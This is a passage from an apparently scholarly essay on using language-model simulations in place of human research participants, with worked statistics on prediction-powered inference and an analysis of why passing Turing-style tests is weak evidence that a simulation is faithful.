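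Guest and Martin (2023), in *On logical inference over brains, behaviour, and artificial neural networks*, examine the inference that this argument opposes, in which researchers observe that a model performs a task as people do and conclude that it works as the mind does. This has the same form as "if it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained", but someone may have washed the street. Similarly, a model that works like a mind should perform like one, but a model that works quite differently might too.

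This is a sound objection to using simulated answers as a theory of human thought. Advocates of simulation can reply that many users don't need a theory. Sailors used tide tables successfully without knowing about gravity, and the clinics could choose the better letter without knowing why it works.

People trust a tide table because someone measured the water at that port and because the table has been right before. Where no one has taken measurements, or where engineers have since dredged the harbour, an explanation of the tides helps in a way that an old table cannot. The clinics' two letters are more like the unmeasured port, since no patient has received either one yet.

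### What makes one thing a model of another

In philosophy of science, surrogative reasoning means learning about one thing by studying a stand-in for it. Flórez Sánchez (2025), in *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, argues that the dispute over simulated participants is fundamentally about what makes such reasoning legitimate.

Some views, called naturalist, hold that a model represents its target because of the properties of both. On these views, a scale model of a bridge represents the bridge because it resembles it in the relevant features. For a wind-tunnel test, those features include shape and stiffness. Engineers reproduce them and know how to convert their measurements into forces on the real bridge. A souvenir with the right colours and tiny lamp posts may look more like the bridge, but it doesn't show how the bridge behaves in a gale. Two bridges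 of the same design also resemble each other closely, but neither is a model of the other.

Non-naturalist views of representation take into account the scientist's purposes and methods. On inferentialism, one such view, a model represents its target if scientists intend it to and can use it to draw inferences about the target. This condition is looser, but resemblance alone does not meet it. Nobody has shown that the tone of a simulated widower's explanation is connected to whether real widowers get vaccinated.

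Flórez Sánchez adds a second problem, epistemic opacity. A process is opaque when people don't know the parts that matter for judging its results. Language models are opaque because no one can follow the billions of calculations behind an answer or say in full what the model learned. Reliabilist philosophers accept an opaque process if its past performance shows that it usually works. Others object that a flawed procedure can produce correct results, so they want to examine the procedure itself.

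These choices broadly lead people to either distrust or trust simulations. Distrustful people usually want evidence that the model's internal processing corresponds to human thought, or at least some understanding of how the model works. Trustful people accept a simulation if its output matches human behaviour, at least in the circumstances where they have tested it. Evidence of such matches is mixed. Flórez Sánchez cites several studies with correlations of 0.9 or more between simulated results and human averages, and several others in which models were inconsistent or failed to match people's opinions.

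The distrustful standard is very hard to meet because researchers have no agreed account of how the human mind works to compare a model with. No one who surveys patients knows how their brains produce the answers either. A survey does not need that knowledge, because the clinics can choose participants at random from the population they want to know about. A simulated participant does not belong to that population, so inferring anything about patients from its answers needs some other justification.

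A model's reliability could justify inferring something about people from its output, but only for the task on which the model has a record. Flórez Sánchez lists the Turing test among the checks that trustful researchers use. Passing it shows that a model reliably sounds human, which newer models can do with almost any content. It doesn't show that the model can predict what patients do. A reliabilist therefore has as much reason as a distrustful critic to set surface resemblance aside, though not to dismiss behavioural matches.

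Flórez Sánchez thinks it is too rigid to reject every use of simulation for lack of guarantees. He also thinks it is careless to assume that an ordinary commercial model offers insight into human psychology, or that success in one area of psychology carries over to another. He sees the models as exploratory tools that do not remove the need for human data.

### Errors in treating output as answers

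Lin's criticism is aimed more directly at research practice. He lists six fallacies behind the idea that models can replace participants:

- Token prediction as human intelligence: researchers treat a system that predicts text as if it had a mind like a person's. A model has a great deal of text about illness and has never been ill.
- The average human: researchers assume that a model answers as the average person would. In the tests Lin reviews, GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony and at puzzles designed to mislead, and worse at recognising a faux pas.
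- Alignment as explanation: researchers take a close match with human data as proof that model and person reach their answers in the same way. Digital and mechanical clocks show the same time by different means.
- Anthropomorphism: researchers attribute beliefs, feelings or a single point of view to a model. Lin's example is the claim that each model can count as only one participant, when the same model can answer as a teenager or a pensioner.
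- Identity essentialisation: researchers prompt a model with a label such as "Black woman", as if the label came with a fixed set of opinions. Lin would rather describe, for instance, a young entrepreneur from Atlanta who cares about sustainable fashion and community development.
- Substitution: researchers use models as a primary source of evidence about the human mind, when they should only supplement human data.

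Lin's points about intelligence and anthropomorphism concern what a model is, and neither shows that a particular forecast is wrong. In discussing intelligence, he repeats the claim that replicating human cognition is computationally intractable, so this part of his case has the gap that Guerzhoy found. The average-human assumption is a mistake, but comparison with human data can expose it. Argyle and colleagues didn't make it, since they simulated particular groups. Lin's advice on identity can improve a prompt without making the answers accurate, and he acknowledges that even a detailed description may reflect the researcher's ideas about which parts of a person's identity matter.

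The substitution fallacy leads to a more serious problem, which Lin calls an epistemic dilemma. Researchers cannot tell from a model's answers alone whether they represent the group being studied. To find out, they need answers from that group, and then the model has not replaced anyone. Past agreement between the model and the group does not solve the problem, because the training text stops at a certain date while attitudes keep changing. If reports of a side effect frightened patients in October, a model trained that spring would have no information about those reports. Lin also warns of a closed loop, in which researchers use models trained on old data to produce new data, and old errors come to look like current facts.

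His dilemma is a decisive argument against doing without human participants altogether. It doesn't show that simulation is worthless, because a smaller number of human answers can check or correct the simulated ones. The clinics might question a few hundred patients instead of several thousand, or use the simulation only to choose which letters to try on real patients. Lin recommends such supplementary uses, provided that researchers confirm the results with human data.

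### If the predictions were perfect

If a future model correctly predicted the result of every new experiment, including those devised after its training ended, Van Rooij and colleagues' claim that such systems cannot even approximate human behaviour would be false, at least for the behaviour in those experiments. Lin's dilemma would also be much weaker, because researchers would need human data only to establish the model's accuracy and check occasionally that it still held, not to answer each new question.

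Whether Crockett and Messeri's objection held would depend on the experiments. If researchers kept to their usual samples and tasks, a perfect record would be no evidence about Bengali-speaking patients opening letters at home, and it might make the researchers overconfident. If the experiments included such patients and settings, the objection about accuracy would no longer hold, but Crockett's concern that researchers neglect questions their tools can't handle would remain.

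Even if a language model accurately predicted what people would do, psychologists would still have to explain why they did it. They could, however, use the model to run thousands of experiments cheaply and discard explanations that conflicted with the results, as astronomers can test a theory of the tides against accurate tables. Lin's warning against treating alignment as explanation would still apply for the same reason. A distrustful philosopher would still want to know how the model worked, partly because this could help show when it might stop working.

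The objection to surface resemblance would also still stand, because a perfect predictor, like the formula fitted to old vaccination records, would not need to sound like a person.

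## The view that simulated answers are measurements to be corrected with human data

Lin's dilemma was that researchers cannot know whether simulated answers are right without collecting human ones. Holders of a third position accept this. They think researchers, who have mostly used human answers to pass or fail a model, could also use them to measure the model's error and subtract it. A cook who tests a kitchen scale with a known weight and finds that it reads 130 grams too heavy can likewise subtract 130 grams from later readings.

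Hullman and colleagues call this approach statistical calibration. They accept validate-then-simulate for exploratory research, which looks for ideas worth testing, but not for confirmatory research, which has to establish whether a hypothesis holds. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models*. They treat the model as a black box and ask what conditions its output must meet to support a conclusion. They can therefore leave open whether the model has learned how people think, the question on which advocates and sceptics disagree most.

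### When simulated answers could stand alone

Plug-in substitution means analysing simulated answers as if they were human answers, without correction. Ludwig and colleagues show that it is valid if there is no training leakage and the model's errors do not shift the quantity the researcher wants to estimate.

Training leakage occurs when the text a model was trained on includes a study's materials or results. Researchers judge a model on studies whose human results they already have. If the model learned those results in training, as seems to have happened with some well-known experiments, its score on them overstates how well it will do on a new study.

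Researchers can prevent this by using a model with published weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and testing it only on material that appeared after the weights were released. They can also test a model on documents that were never public. Drawing the test cases at random from a complete list, as in the earlier example of games, works too, because material the model has memorised then turns up in the test about as often as in the whole list. Ludwig and colleagues tried telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, but this did not work. The problem is unlikely to affect the clinics, since nobody outside their offices has seen letters A and B.

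The condition on errors is harder to meet. If the clinics want an average, the simulated answers must have the same average as the human ones, though errors about individual patients can cancel out. If they want a treatment effect, the average error must be the same under both letters. Suppose true uptake is 30 per cent for letter A and 33 per cent for letter B. If the model overstates both by 10 percentage points, it predicts 40 and 43 per cent, and the difference of 3 points is still right. If it overstates uptake by 10 points for letter A and 12 for letter B, perhaps because a booked appointment reads like good service, the simulated effect is 5 points. Hullman and colleagues take the requirement of equal average errors from Perkowski, who calls it the treatment-invariant simulation assumption.

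High accuracy does not guarantee that the condition holds. Ludwig and colleagues prove that even if a researcher knew that every answer was off by no more than a small amount, the errors could still fall in a pattern that distorts the result. Only a model that reproduced every human answer exactly would be safe for every analysis. Approximate answers can be good enough for a particular analysis, but the researcher has to show this with human data on the same question. Hullman and colleagues observe that anyone who could be confident that the answers were good enough would no longer need the simulation.

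### Errors that average zero

An error can vanish from the overall average and still distort a comparison between groups. Suppose the clinics want to know how much likelier patients are to come this winter if they have had a flu vaccine before. Let Z be 1 for the 16,000 patients who have had one and 0 for the 4,000 who have not, and let Y be 1 if a patient gets vaccinated this winter. The clinics would fit the regression

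Y = β₀ + β₁Z + η,

where β₀ is the uptake among patients who have never had the vaccine, β₁ is the difference between the groups, and η is whatever else affects each patient. If 10 per cent of the never-vaccinated come and 35 per cent of the others, β₁ is 25 percentage points and overall uptake is 30 per cent.

Now let the clinics use simulated answers, which equal Y plus an error ε. With a large enough sample, the regression gives

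β̃₁ = β₁ + Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z).

The added term measures how strongly the errors vary with Z. When Z has only two values, it is the average error in one group minus the average error in the other. Suppose the model exaggerates the force of habit and predicts 36 per cent uptake for patients with an earlier vaccination and 6 per cent for those without. Its errors are +1 point for the first group, which makes up four fifths of the patients, and −4 points for the second. These errors average zero, so the model gets the overall uptake of 30 per cent right, but it estimates the difference between the groups as 30 points when it is actually 25.

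Errors of this kind are likely whenever a model is more accurate for some people than for others or exaggerates what is typical of a group, and a model that relies on stereotypes does both.

Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, showed how much such errors can distort results. They studied a related use of language models, labelling documents, for instance marking which social media posts contain hate speech. They generated artificial data, so that they knew the true answer, and gave 90 per cent of the documents the correct label. When they used the labels in a regression, the estimate was off by roughly 30 per cent, according to Hullman and colleagues, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time.

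A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of a study, 95 in 100 such ranges contain the true value. Its width depends on the sample size and the spread of the data. The calculation does not account for systematic error in the labels, so when there is such an error, a large sample gives a narrow range around the wrong value. The 30 per cent figure is specific to the data that Egami and colleagues generated, and a different pattern of errors would do more or less harm. In other studies, too, 90 per cent accuracy does not rule out an error of that size.

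Ludwig and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They had five OpenAI models label financial headlines from 2019 as good, bad or neutral news for the company, using nine versions of the prompt with each model, and then related the labels to the company's share price. The size and even the direction of the estimated relationship depended on the model and prompt. A researcher could try all 45 combinations and report whichever gave the most interesting result. Comparing several models is not a reliable check, because models learn from much of the same text and tend to make the same mistakes.

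### Correcting an average

The usual correction is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2023. It combines a few trustworthy measurements with many easily obtained predictions. Suppose the clinics draw 200 of their 20,000 patients at random, read letter B to them over the telephone, and ask whether they would keep the appointment. 42 per cent say yes. The clinics also give a model the records of the same 200 patients and of 10,000 others, and have it answer the same question for each patient. The model's answers average 0.55 for the 200 and 0.57 for the 10,000.

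If the clinics used plug-in substitution, they would report 57 per cent. The PPI estimate of the mean is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Yᵢ − λ · [ (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) − (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) ].

- (1/n) Σ Yᵢ is the average of the human answers, here 0.42 from n = 200 people.
- (1/n) Σ f(Xᵢ) is the average of the model's answers for those same people, 0.55. X stands for what the clinics tell the model about a patient, and f(X) for the answer it gives.
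- (1/N) Σ f(X̃ⱼ) is the average of the model's answers for the N = 10,000 other patients, 0.57.
- λ is a weight, usually between 0 and 1, that sets how much the simulated answers count.

At full weight, λ = 1, the estimate is 0.42 − (0.55 − 0.57) = 0.44, which equals 0.57 − (0.55 − 0.42). The model was 13 points too high for the 200 patients whose answers the clinics know, so they take 13 points off its figure for the others. At λ = 0, the clinics ignore the model and report 0.42.

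The correction can also be understood as an adjustment to the human figure. The model's average for the 200 patients is slightly lower than its average for the 10,000, which suggests that the telephone sample happened to include too many reluctant patients. The clinics therefore raise the human figure a little.

The method works because the two simulated averages estimate the same thing, the average answer the model would give for the whole population. They therefore differ only by chance, however biased the model is, so subtracting any fixed multiple of their difference leaves the estimate centred on the true human average. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses the human average as the average prediction plus the average error of the predictions. The average prediction is easy to estimate very precisely, but estimating the average error requires human answers.

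This guarantee depends on how the clinics choose the 200 patients. If those who answer the telephone are healthier or more patient than the rest, the corrected estimate will reflect that difference, as it would in an ordinary survey. The clinics must also not have trained the model on these patients' answers, or its errors for them would be unusually small. But they do not have to rule out all training leakage, which helps considerably when they use a commercial model whose training data outsiders have not seen.

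Egami and colleagues use a version of the method for documents. Experts label a random subset, and the researchers know each document's chance of being chosen. If the experts label 100 documents out of 10,000, that chance is 1 in 100, so the researchers count each error the experts find in the model's labels 100 times to account for errors in the documents they did not read. Across 18 datasets, the corrected results had little bias, and their confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should.

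Ludwig and colleagues ran a similar test on US congressional bills that trained people had already labelled by policy area. They drew 5,000 bills, used the human labels for only 250, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of model, prompt and question. The corrected estimates were nearly unbiased and more accurate than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. With this correction, every prompt leads to an estimate of the same human quantity, so researchers are much less tempted to search for a convenient prompt. Some temptation remains because results still differ between prompts by chance, and *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) advises researchers to fix the procedure in advance.

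The correction brings the simulated answers into line with whatever the human answers measure. In the telephone example, the human answers measure what patients say they would do, so the correction doesn't remove the gap between stated intentions and actual vaccinations.

The correction also applies only to the population the clinics sampled. A random 200 will include only about six of the 600 Bengali-speaking patients. An average error from six people is nearly worthless, so the clinics would have to sample more Bengali speakers on purpose. Statistical calibration does not help where nobody can collect human answers, as with past decades.

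### How much the simulated answers add

A correct average is no use if it is too imprecise, so the method's value depends on how much it narrows the margin of error. Let σ_Y be the standard deviation of the human answers, σ_f that of the simulated answers, and ρ the correlation between the two across the same people. The variance of the estimate, which is the square of its standard error, is

Var(θ̂) = σ_Y²/n + λ²σ_f²(1/n + 1/N) − 2λρσ_Yσ_f/n.

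The first term is the variance of the human average on its own. The second is the noise added by the two simulated averages. The third is the benefit of using the simulated answers. When the 200 happen to include many reluctant patients, both their own answers and the model's answers for them are low, so subtracting one from the other removes part of the sampling error.

The weight that makes the variance smallest is

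λ* = ρ · (σ_Y/σ_f) · N/(N + n),

and with this weight the variance becomes

Var(θ̂) = (σ_Y²/n) · (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n)).

The clinics can therefore treat their n human answers as worth

n / (1 − ρ² · N/(N + n))

human answers. Statisticians call this number the effective sample size. For the clinics' 200 patients and 10,000 simulated ones it comes to the following.

| Correlation ρ between simulated and human answers | What the 200 human answers are worth |
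|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 |
| 0.35 | 227 |
| 0.5 | 265 |
| 0.7 | 385 |
| 0.9 | 971 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a moderate correlation adds little. Bias does not enter the formula, so a model that is always 30 points too high can be very useful if it ranks patients correctly. A model that gives every patient the same answer is useless here, even if that answer equals the human average, because its answers contain no information about how patients differ.

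The relevant correlation is between simulated and human answers to one question, compared person by person. Published correlations of 0.9 often compare average results across many questions or experiments, and a model can predict those averages well while predicting individuals poorly.

If human and simulated answers have the same spread and N is large, giving the simulated answers full weight (λ = 1) makes the estimate less precise than the human average alone whenever ρ is below 0.5. *PPI++* (2023) introduced the adjustable weight for this reason, and with a well-chosen weight the estimate is at least as precise as the human average. In the clinics' case, a correlation of 0.35 gives a best weight of about 0.34. The estimate is then 0.427, compared with 0.42 from the human answers alone and 0.44 at full weight. The clinics would have to estimate the best weight from their own data, and with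 few human answers they could get it wrong.

In *The Mixed Subjects Design*, Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025) developed the method for experiments on people. They treat human participants as the gold standard and model predictions as "potentially informative observations". Their "PPI correlation" plays the role of ρ for quantities other than a mean. In their main demonstration, they added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas. The combined data were no more informative than 11,275 human decisions would have been.

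By the formula for a mean, that gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. About 78 predictions added as much information as one more human decision. More predictions would hardly have helped, because even an unlimited number at that correlation would raise the total only to the equivalent of about 11,400 human decisions. Krsteski and colleagues applied the method to two large surveys with 100 human responses and gained up to 14 per cent, the equivalent of 14 more people.

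Hullman and colleagues give three reasons for such modest gains. Models do not yet predict individuals well, and earlier versions of the method did not use the data as efficiently as they could have. Both can improve, and a stronger model than those available to Broska and colleagues may well reach a higher correlation. The third reason is that many people have no settled view on a political question and answer it differently when asked again, and no model can predict changes that are more or less random.

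The consistency of human answers therefore limits the gain. Suppose people's answers to a question correlate at 0.6 with their own answers two weeks later, and the differences are random. Then ρ² cannot exceed 0.6 however good the model becomes, and an estimate from 200 human answers plus model predictions can be no more precise than one from 500 human answers alone. Labels for documents are more consistent, since trained readers mostly agree on what a bill is about. This partly explains why Ludwig and colleagues' results look better than those from surveys and experiments.

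### Whether the human sample is enough by itself

Hullman and colleagues question their own recommendation by asking whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the model's error reliably would "be just as happy using human responses alone".

The human data alone would often lead to the same conclusion. The clinics' 200 telephone answers give an estimate of 42 per cent, with a margin of error of about 6.8 points. The whole range lies below 50 per cent, which is enough if the clinics only want to know whether most patients would keep the appointment. Adding 10,000 simulated patients, with a correlation of 0.35 between simulated and human answers, reduces the margin to 6.4 points and doesn't change the conclusion.

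Ludwig and colleagues reply that the comparison is a matter of precision and cost. Human labels give an unbiased estimate with or without model outputs, but adding the outputs makes the estimate more precise if the model's errors vary little compared with the human answers. They say that model outputs "amplify" a small human sample and do not replace it. The clinics did not need a narrower margin of error, but researchers looking for small effects do. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) note in *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* that such studies often need thousands of participants at several dollars each.

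Rough sums show when the reply succeeds. Suppose a survey pays 10,000 people $5 each. A gain as large as Broska and colleagues' is worth another 1,275 people, or $6,375. At the half a cent per simulated participant that Lam and colleagues paid, 100,000 predictions cost $500. For the clinics' 200 patients, the gain is worth 27 people, or $135, and the predictions cost $50. The remaining $85 is less than a statistician would charge for an hour or two. Broska and colleagues offer a calculation that finds the best mix of human participants and predictions for a given budget. When correlations are low, the best mix may include very few predictions or none.

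The comparison also has to include other information researchers already have. For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point difference between letters A and B, the clinics would need about 7,500 patients in a trial. Predictions with a correlation of 0.35 with the outcome could cut this to about 6,600. But the clinics also know who came last winter, and they could add that to an ordinary regression at no extra cost. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* recommends treating a model's predictions as one more background variable in such a regression. In its test on data from a technology platform, predictions based on users' past activity added little beyond each user's earlier value of the outcome.

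In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025), corrected predictions beat ordinary adjustment for background variables in simulations modelled on a real clinical trial. The gain evidently depends on the setting and should be largest where the predictions draw on text that a simple regression cannot use, such as interview transcripts.

*AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* also objects to the mixed subjects design itself, arguing that counting predictions as "additional subjects" changes the question, because the study then estimates an average over people and simulated participants together. This seems a fairer criticism of the name than of the estimate. The formula above both adds and subtracts the model's average, so only the human average remains, provided that the simulated participants represent the same population.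 In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka avoid the difficulty by describing predictions as auxiliary measurements within an experiment on people. They derive estimates of the treatment effect that are unbiased even in small samples.

The clinics could simply randomise the letters. They have to send 20,000 anyway, and the vaccination records will show who came, so each human answer costs them almost nothing. The correction is more useful to researchers when each outcome is expensive to measure, for example because it requires a home visit or a blood test. Hullman and colleagues mention health interventions, where precision matters a lot and budgets are limited.

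### Letting models suggest and people decide

In the simulate-then-validate approach, researchers use a model only to choose what to try on people, so they do not have to meet the conditions for substituting simulated answers for human ones or correct the simulated answers with human data.

How much effort the model saves depends on how often it picks ideas that don't work. Suppose the clinics draft 100 letters, of which 10 would do better than the present one. If the model picks 8 of these 10 and 27 of the other 90, the shortlist has 35 letters, and the chance that a letter drawn from it is good rises from 10 to 23 per cent. If the model instead picks 80 per cent of the good letters and 80 per cent of the others, the shortlist has 80 letters, 8 of them good, and the chance is still 10 per cent.

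Current models tend towards this kind of over-approval. Hullman and colleagues report that simulated experiments usually find larger effects than human ones, and often find significant effects where people showed none. Many effects in social science are small, so even a slight bias in the model can make a useless idea look promising. Small human pilot studies are instead noisy, and a result that looks significant in one is often a false alarm. A simulation removes most of that noise but adds the model's bias.

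Manning and colleagues tested how well a model can find the direction of an effect. They gave it a diagram of the factors that might influence an outcome in scenes such as bargaining over a mug or bidding in an auction, and it simulated many rounds with those factors varied. Across four scenes and 12 possible influences, the simulated effect had the same sign as the human one 10 times. Random guessing would do as well only about 2 per cent of the time, so the model clearly had some information. But the direction of an effect can be easy to guess in scenes like these, since a buyer with more money is more likely to buy, and a fairer test would compare the model with people's guesses. Twelve influences is also a small sample, and both errors concerned smaller effects, where researchers most need help because large effects are easier to find without a simulation.

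Some researchers therefore suggest using simulations only to rank ideas, not to predict the size of effects. These rankings are less precise than they look, because a model may put letter 3 above letter 7 when its predictions can't reliably distinguish them. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories publish how they used simulation to choose a study, along with the human results that followed. With enough of these reports, researchers in a field could work out how far to trust a ranking.

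## Why passing for human says less as models become more fluent

Correcting a simulation takes time and money because researchers have to collect human answers. Reading the simulated answers is free, and it can feel like a check. When the clinics' staff read that a simulated widower always means to ring and then the week is gone, they recognise patients they have met, and they trust the 72 per cent for letter B a little more. Whether they should depends on how often a simulation that was wrong about the letters would have produced an equally convincing widower, and they can't learn that from his reply.

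### Measuring evidence

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a hypothesis H and an observation E,

LR = P(E | H) / P(E | not H).

The clinics' simulation is faithful if it predicts the letters' effect on real patients to within one percentage point. It passes a reader test if readers cannot tell its replies from real ones. If a faithful simulation is five times as likely to pass as an unfaithful one, a pass is fairly good evidence that the simulation is faithful. If both are equally likely to pass, a pass is no evidence either way. If a faithful simulation is less likely to pass than an unfaithful one, a pass is evidence against faithfulness.

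Bayes' rule gives the effect on the clinics' confidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = LR × P(H) / P(not H).

The fraction on the right is the odds before the test that the simulation is faithful, and the fraction on the left is those odds after the test.

Suppose, for illustration, that faithful simulations pass the reader test 90 per cent of the time. Unfaithful ones passed 10 per cent of the time some years ago, when they wrote clumsily, and pass 85 per cent now that they write well. Before the test, the clinics think there is a 30 per cent chance that their simulation is faithful.

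| | Older models | Current models |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful simulations that pass | 90% | 90% |
| Unfaithful simulations that pass | 10% | 85% |
| Likelihood ratio of a pass | 9 | 1.06 |
| Clinics' confidence after a pass | 79% | 31% |
| Clinics' confidence after a failure | 5% | 22% |

A confidence of 30 per cent means odds of 0.3 / 0.7, or 0.43. With older models, a pass multiplies the odds by 9, to 3.86, which raises the confidence to 79 per cent, whereas with current models it multiplies them by 1.06, to 0.45, or 31 per cent.

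In a hypothetical set of 1,000 simulations, 300 are faithful and 270 of those pass for human. With less fluent models, 70 of the 700 unfaithful simulations also pass, so 270 of the 340 passes (79%) come from faithful ones. With more fluent models, 595 unfaithful simulations pass, so only 270 of the 865 passes (31%) come from faithful ones. Faithful simulations pass as often as before, but passing is now much weaker evidence that a simulation is faithful.

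The clinics would gain little by repeating a weak test on the same model. If the model writes well, it writes well every time, so the fortieth convincing patient adds almost no evidence beyond the first. Thirty-nine independent passes at a ratio of 1.06 would together be about as strong as one pass at a ratio of 9, but 39 replies from one model are not independent.

### Where the resemblance comes from

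Until recently, nearly all fluent, responsive language came from people, so it was reasonable to take it as a sign of a human mind. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, argues that people still rely on this rule of thumb, which now misleads them about machines. He warns that people may also wrongly conclude that humans must think as language models do because both produce similar sentences.

The rule has stopped working because developers train models to predict human writing, which makes the output resemble human writing on every topic, including those on which the training text contains little information about what people do. Many people have written about appointments they kept putting off, so a model trained on their writing can produce the widower's sentence. But the training text may contain nothing about whether widowers are more likely to turn up after receiving letter B.

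*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about machine consciousness. It describes language models as "anthropomimetic", meaning that developers design and train them to reproduce the observable patterns of human conversation. Nobody has trained an animal that behaves as if it were in pain to imitate human sufferers, whereas a model's behaviour has "a competing explanation", namely its training. Likewise, a simulated patient may sound real because of the model's training rather than because it faithfully represents real patients.

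Assistant training makes model output resemble human writing more in some ways and less in others. Developers train models on people's ratings, which reward replies that readers find clear and sympathetic, but the training also produces the uniform manner described earlier. A researcher can remove much of that uniformity with a persona prompt or some samples of casual writing, neither of which has to contain any information about how people respond to letters.

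Researchers now choose among models that are all fluent, so fluency can't help them tell which ones predict people accurately. Testing whether readers took a model's output for human writing had some value when models varied more in fluency, because a model that can barely finish a sentence is probably poor at predicting people too, and better models may be better at both.

### Turing tests

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the version of Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game in which a judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. According to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, the judge saw both conversations on a split screen and had five minutes. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 students and 158 online workers, and later ran a 15-minute version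 with another 205 online workers.

In a short prompt, Jones and Bergen told some models only that they were in a Turing test. They gave other versions a persona prompt, which described an introverted young person who knew internet culture and its slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a 1960s program that matches patterns in what the user types.

| System | Length of test | Judges chose it as the human | Likelihood ratio of the verdict "human" |
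|---|---|---|---|
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 5 minutes | 21% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 5 minutes | 36% | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.5, persona | 5 minutes | 73% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, no persona | 5 minutes | 38% | 1.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 5 minutes | 56% | 0.8 |
| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% | 4.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, persona | 15 minutes | 56% | 0.8 |
| GPT-5, persona | 15 minutes | 59% | 0.7 |

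The last column concerns a simpler hypothesis than faithfulness, that the writer is a person. Judges took GPT-4.5 with its persona to be the human in 73 per cent of its conversations and chose the person in the other 27 per cent, so the ratio is 27 / 73, or about 0.4. A judge's verdict that a writer was human had therefore become evidence that the writer was the machine, whereas against ELIZA it was moderately good evidence that the writer was a person.

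Judges mostly made small talk about daily life, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick as human the writer who made small typing errors, didn't know something, or answered directly and informally. A persona prompt can make a model do all of these. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen argues that the Turing test increasingly measures "humanlikeness" rather than the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

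The effect of the persona prompt matters most for simulation. It raised GPT-4.5's success rate from 36 to 73 per cent without changing the model's weights or adding any data about human behaviour. If the clinics had tested their simulation on readers before and after adding such a prompt, it would have gone from failing to passing, but they would have had no more reason to trust its figure for letter B. Jones and Bergen did not test whether GPT-4.5 predicts what anyone does. Their results show only that a system can pass for human without being built to represent any particular group of people faithfully.

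In *Perceived AGI*, Cochinescu (2026) treats how human a chatbot seems as something to design separately from its ability. He proposes that users attribute an inner life to a chatbot when it seems to have a daily rhythm, admits doubt, keeps a consistent voice and shows a preference for them. A designer could change all of these without changing the underlying model. These are predictions he has not yet tested on people, although GPT-4.5's results with and without a persona are consistent with them. If he is right, a simulated patient who hesitates and apologises for rambling would seem more real, regardless of how well it forecast real patients' behaviour.

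### Absent information and unread information

*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why readers may fail to tell human and machine text apart. Either the texts contain no information about who wrote them, so no reader could do better than guess, or the information is there and the readers fail to use it. In the second case, passing for human depends on the readers as much as on the machine.

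Zhao and colleagues tested this with the Strange Stories, short tales about deception, irony or misunderstanding that end with a question about what a character is thinking or doing. Each of 3,824 people read one story and two answers to its question, one by a person and one by a model. Half had to find the model's answer and half the person's. The researchers also gave the models the same task.

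They measured performance by sensitivity, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), which separates skill from a habit of choosing whichever answer comes first. A judge who guesses scores 0. For a judge with no such habit, a d′ of 1 means about 69 per cent correct choices and a d′ of 2 about 84 per cent.

| Judges | Model that wrote the answers | d′ when finding the model's answer | d′ when finding the person's answer |
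|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

People became much worse at telling human answers from model answers with the newer generation of models. In the GPT-5 experiment, they did little better than chance when they had to find the person's answer. GPT-4's negative score means that it usually mistook its own answers for the human ones. GPT-5 did better than people, even though its answers were harder to spot than GPT-4's.

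A simple statistical classifier, using features such as length, punctuation and typing errors, separated human answers from GPT-4's with 98 per cent accuracy and from GPT-5's with 92.5 per cent. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, but GPT-5's were not, and differed instead in having denser punctuation and fewer typing errors. Many readers still judged by length. Frequent chatbot users had adjusted to the new signs when looking for the model's answer, which suggests that other readers were relying on what they had learned from older models. Zhao and colleagues had not told the models to imitate people, so the growing resemblance probably came from general improvement in the models.

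Making the reader test harder improves it only if the added difficulty mainly affects unfaithful simulations. Replacing human readers with GPT-5 would make the test harder, which would help a website that wants to detect machine-written text but would not help the clinics. Faithful and unfaithful simulations built on GPT-5 punctuate equally densely. If the judge caught both 85 per cent of the time, both would pass 15 per cent of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be 1.

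Zhao and colleagues used only answers that had earned full marks, so that judges could not identify the machine by its mistakes. This made sense for an experiment about writing, but it hid a difference in accuracy between the models and people. In the data for the GPT-4 comparison, 119 of the model's 120 answers had full marks, compared with 295 of 400 human answers (74 per cent). All 120 of GPT-5's answers had full marks. A researcher who used GPT-4's answers to estimate how often people earn full marks on the Strange Stories would have been wrong by about 25 percentage points, and the judges could not have noticed the error because they saw only full-mark answers.

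### Sounding right and meaning the same

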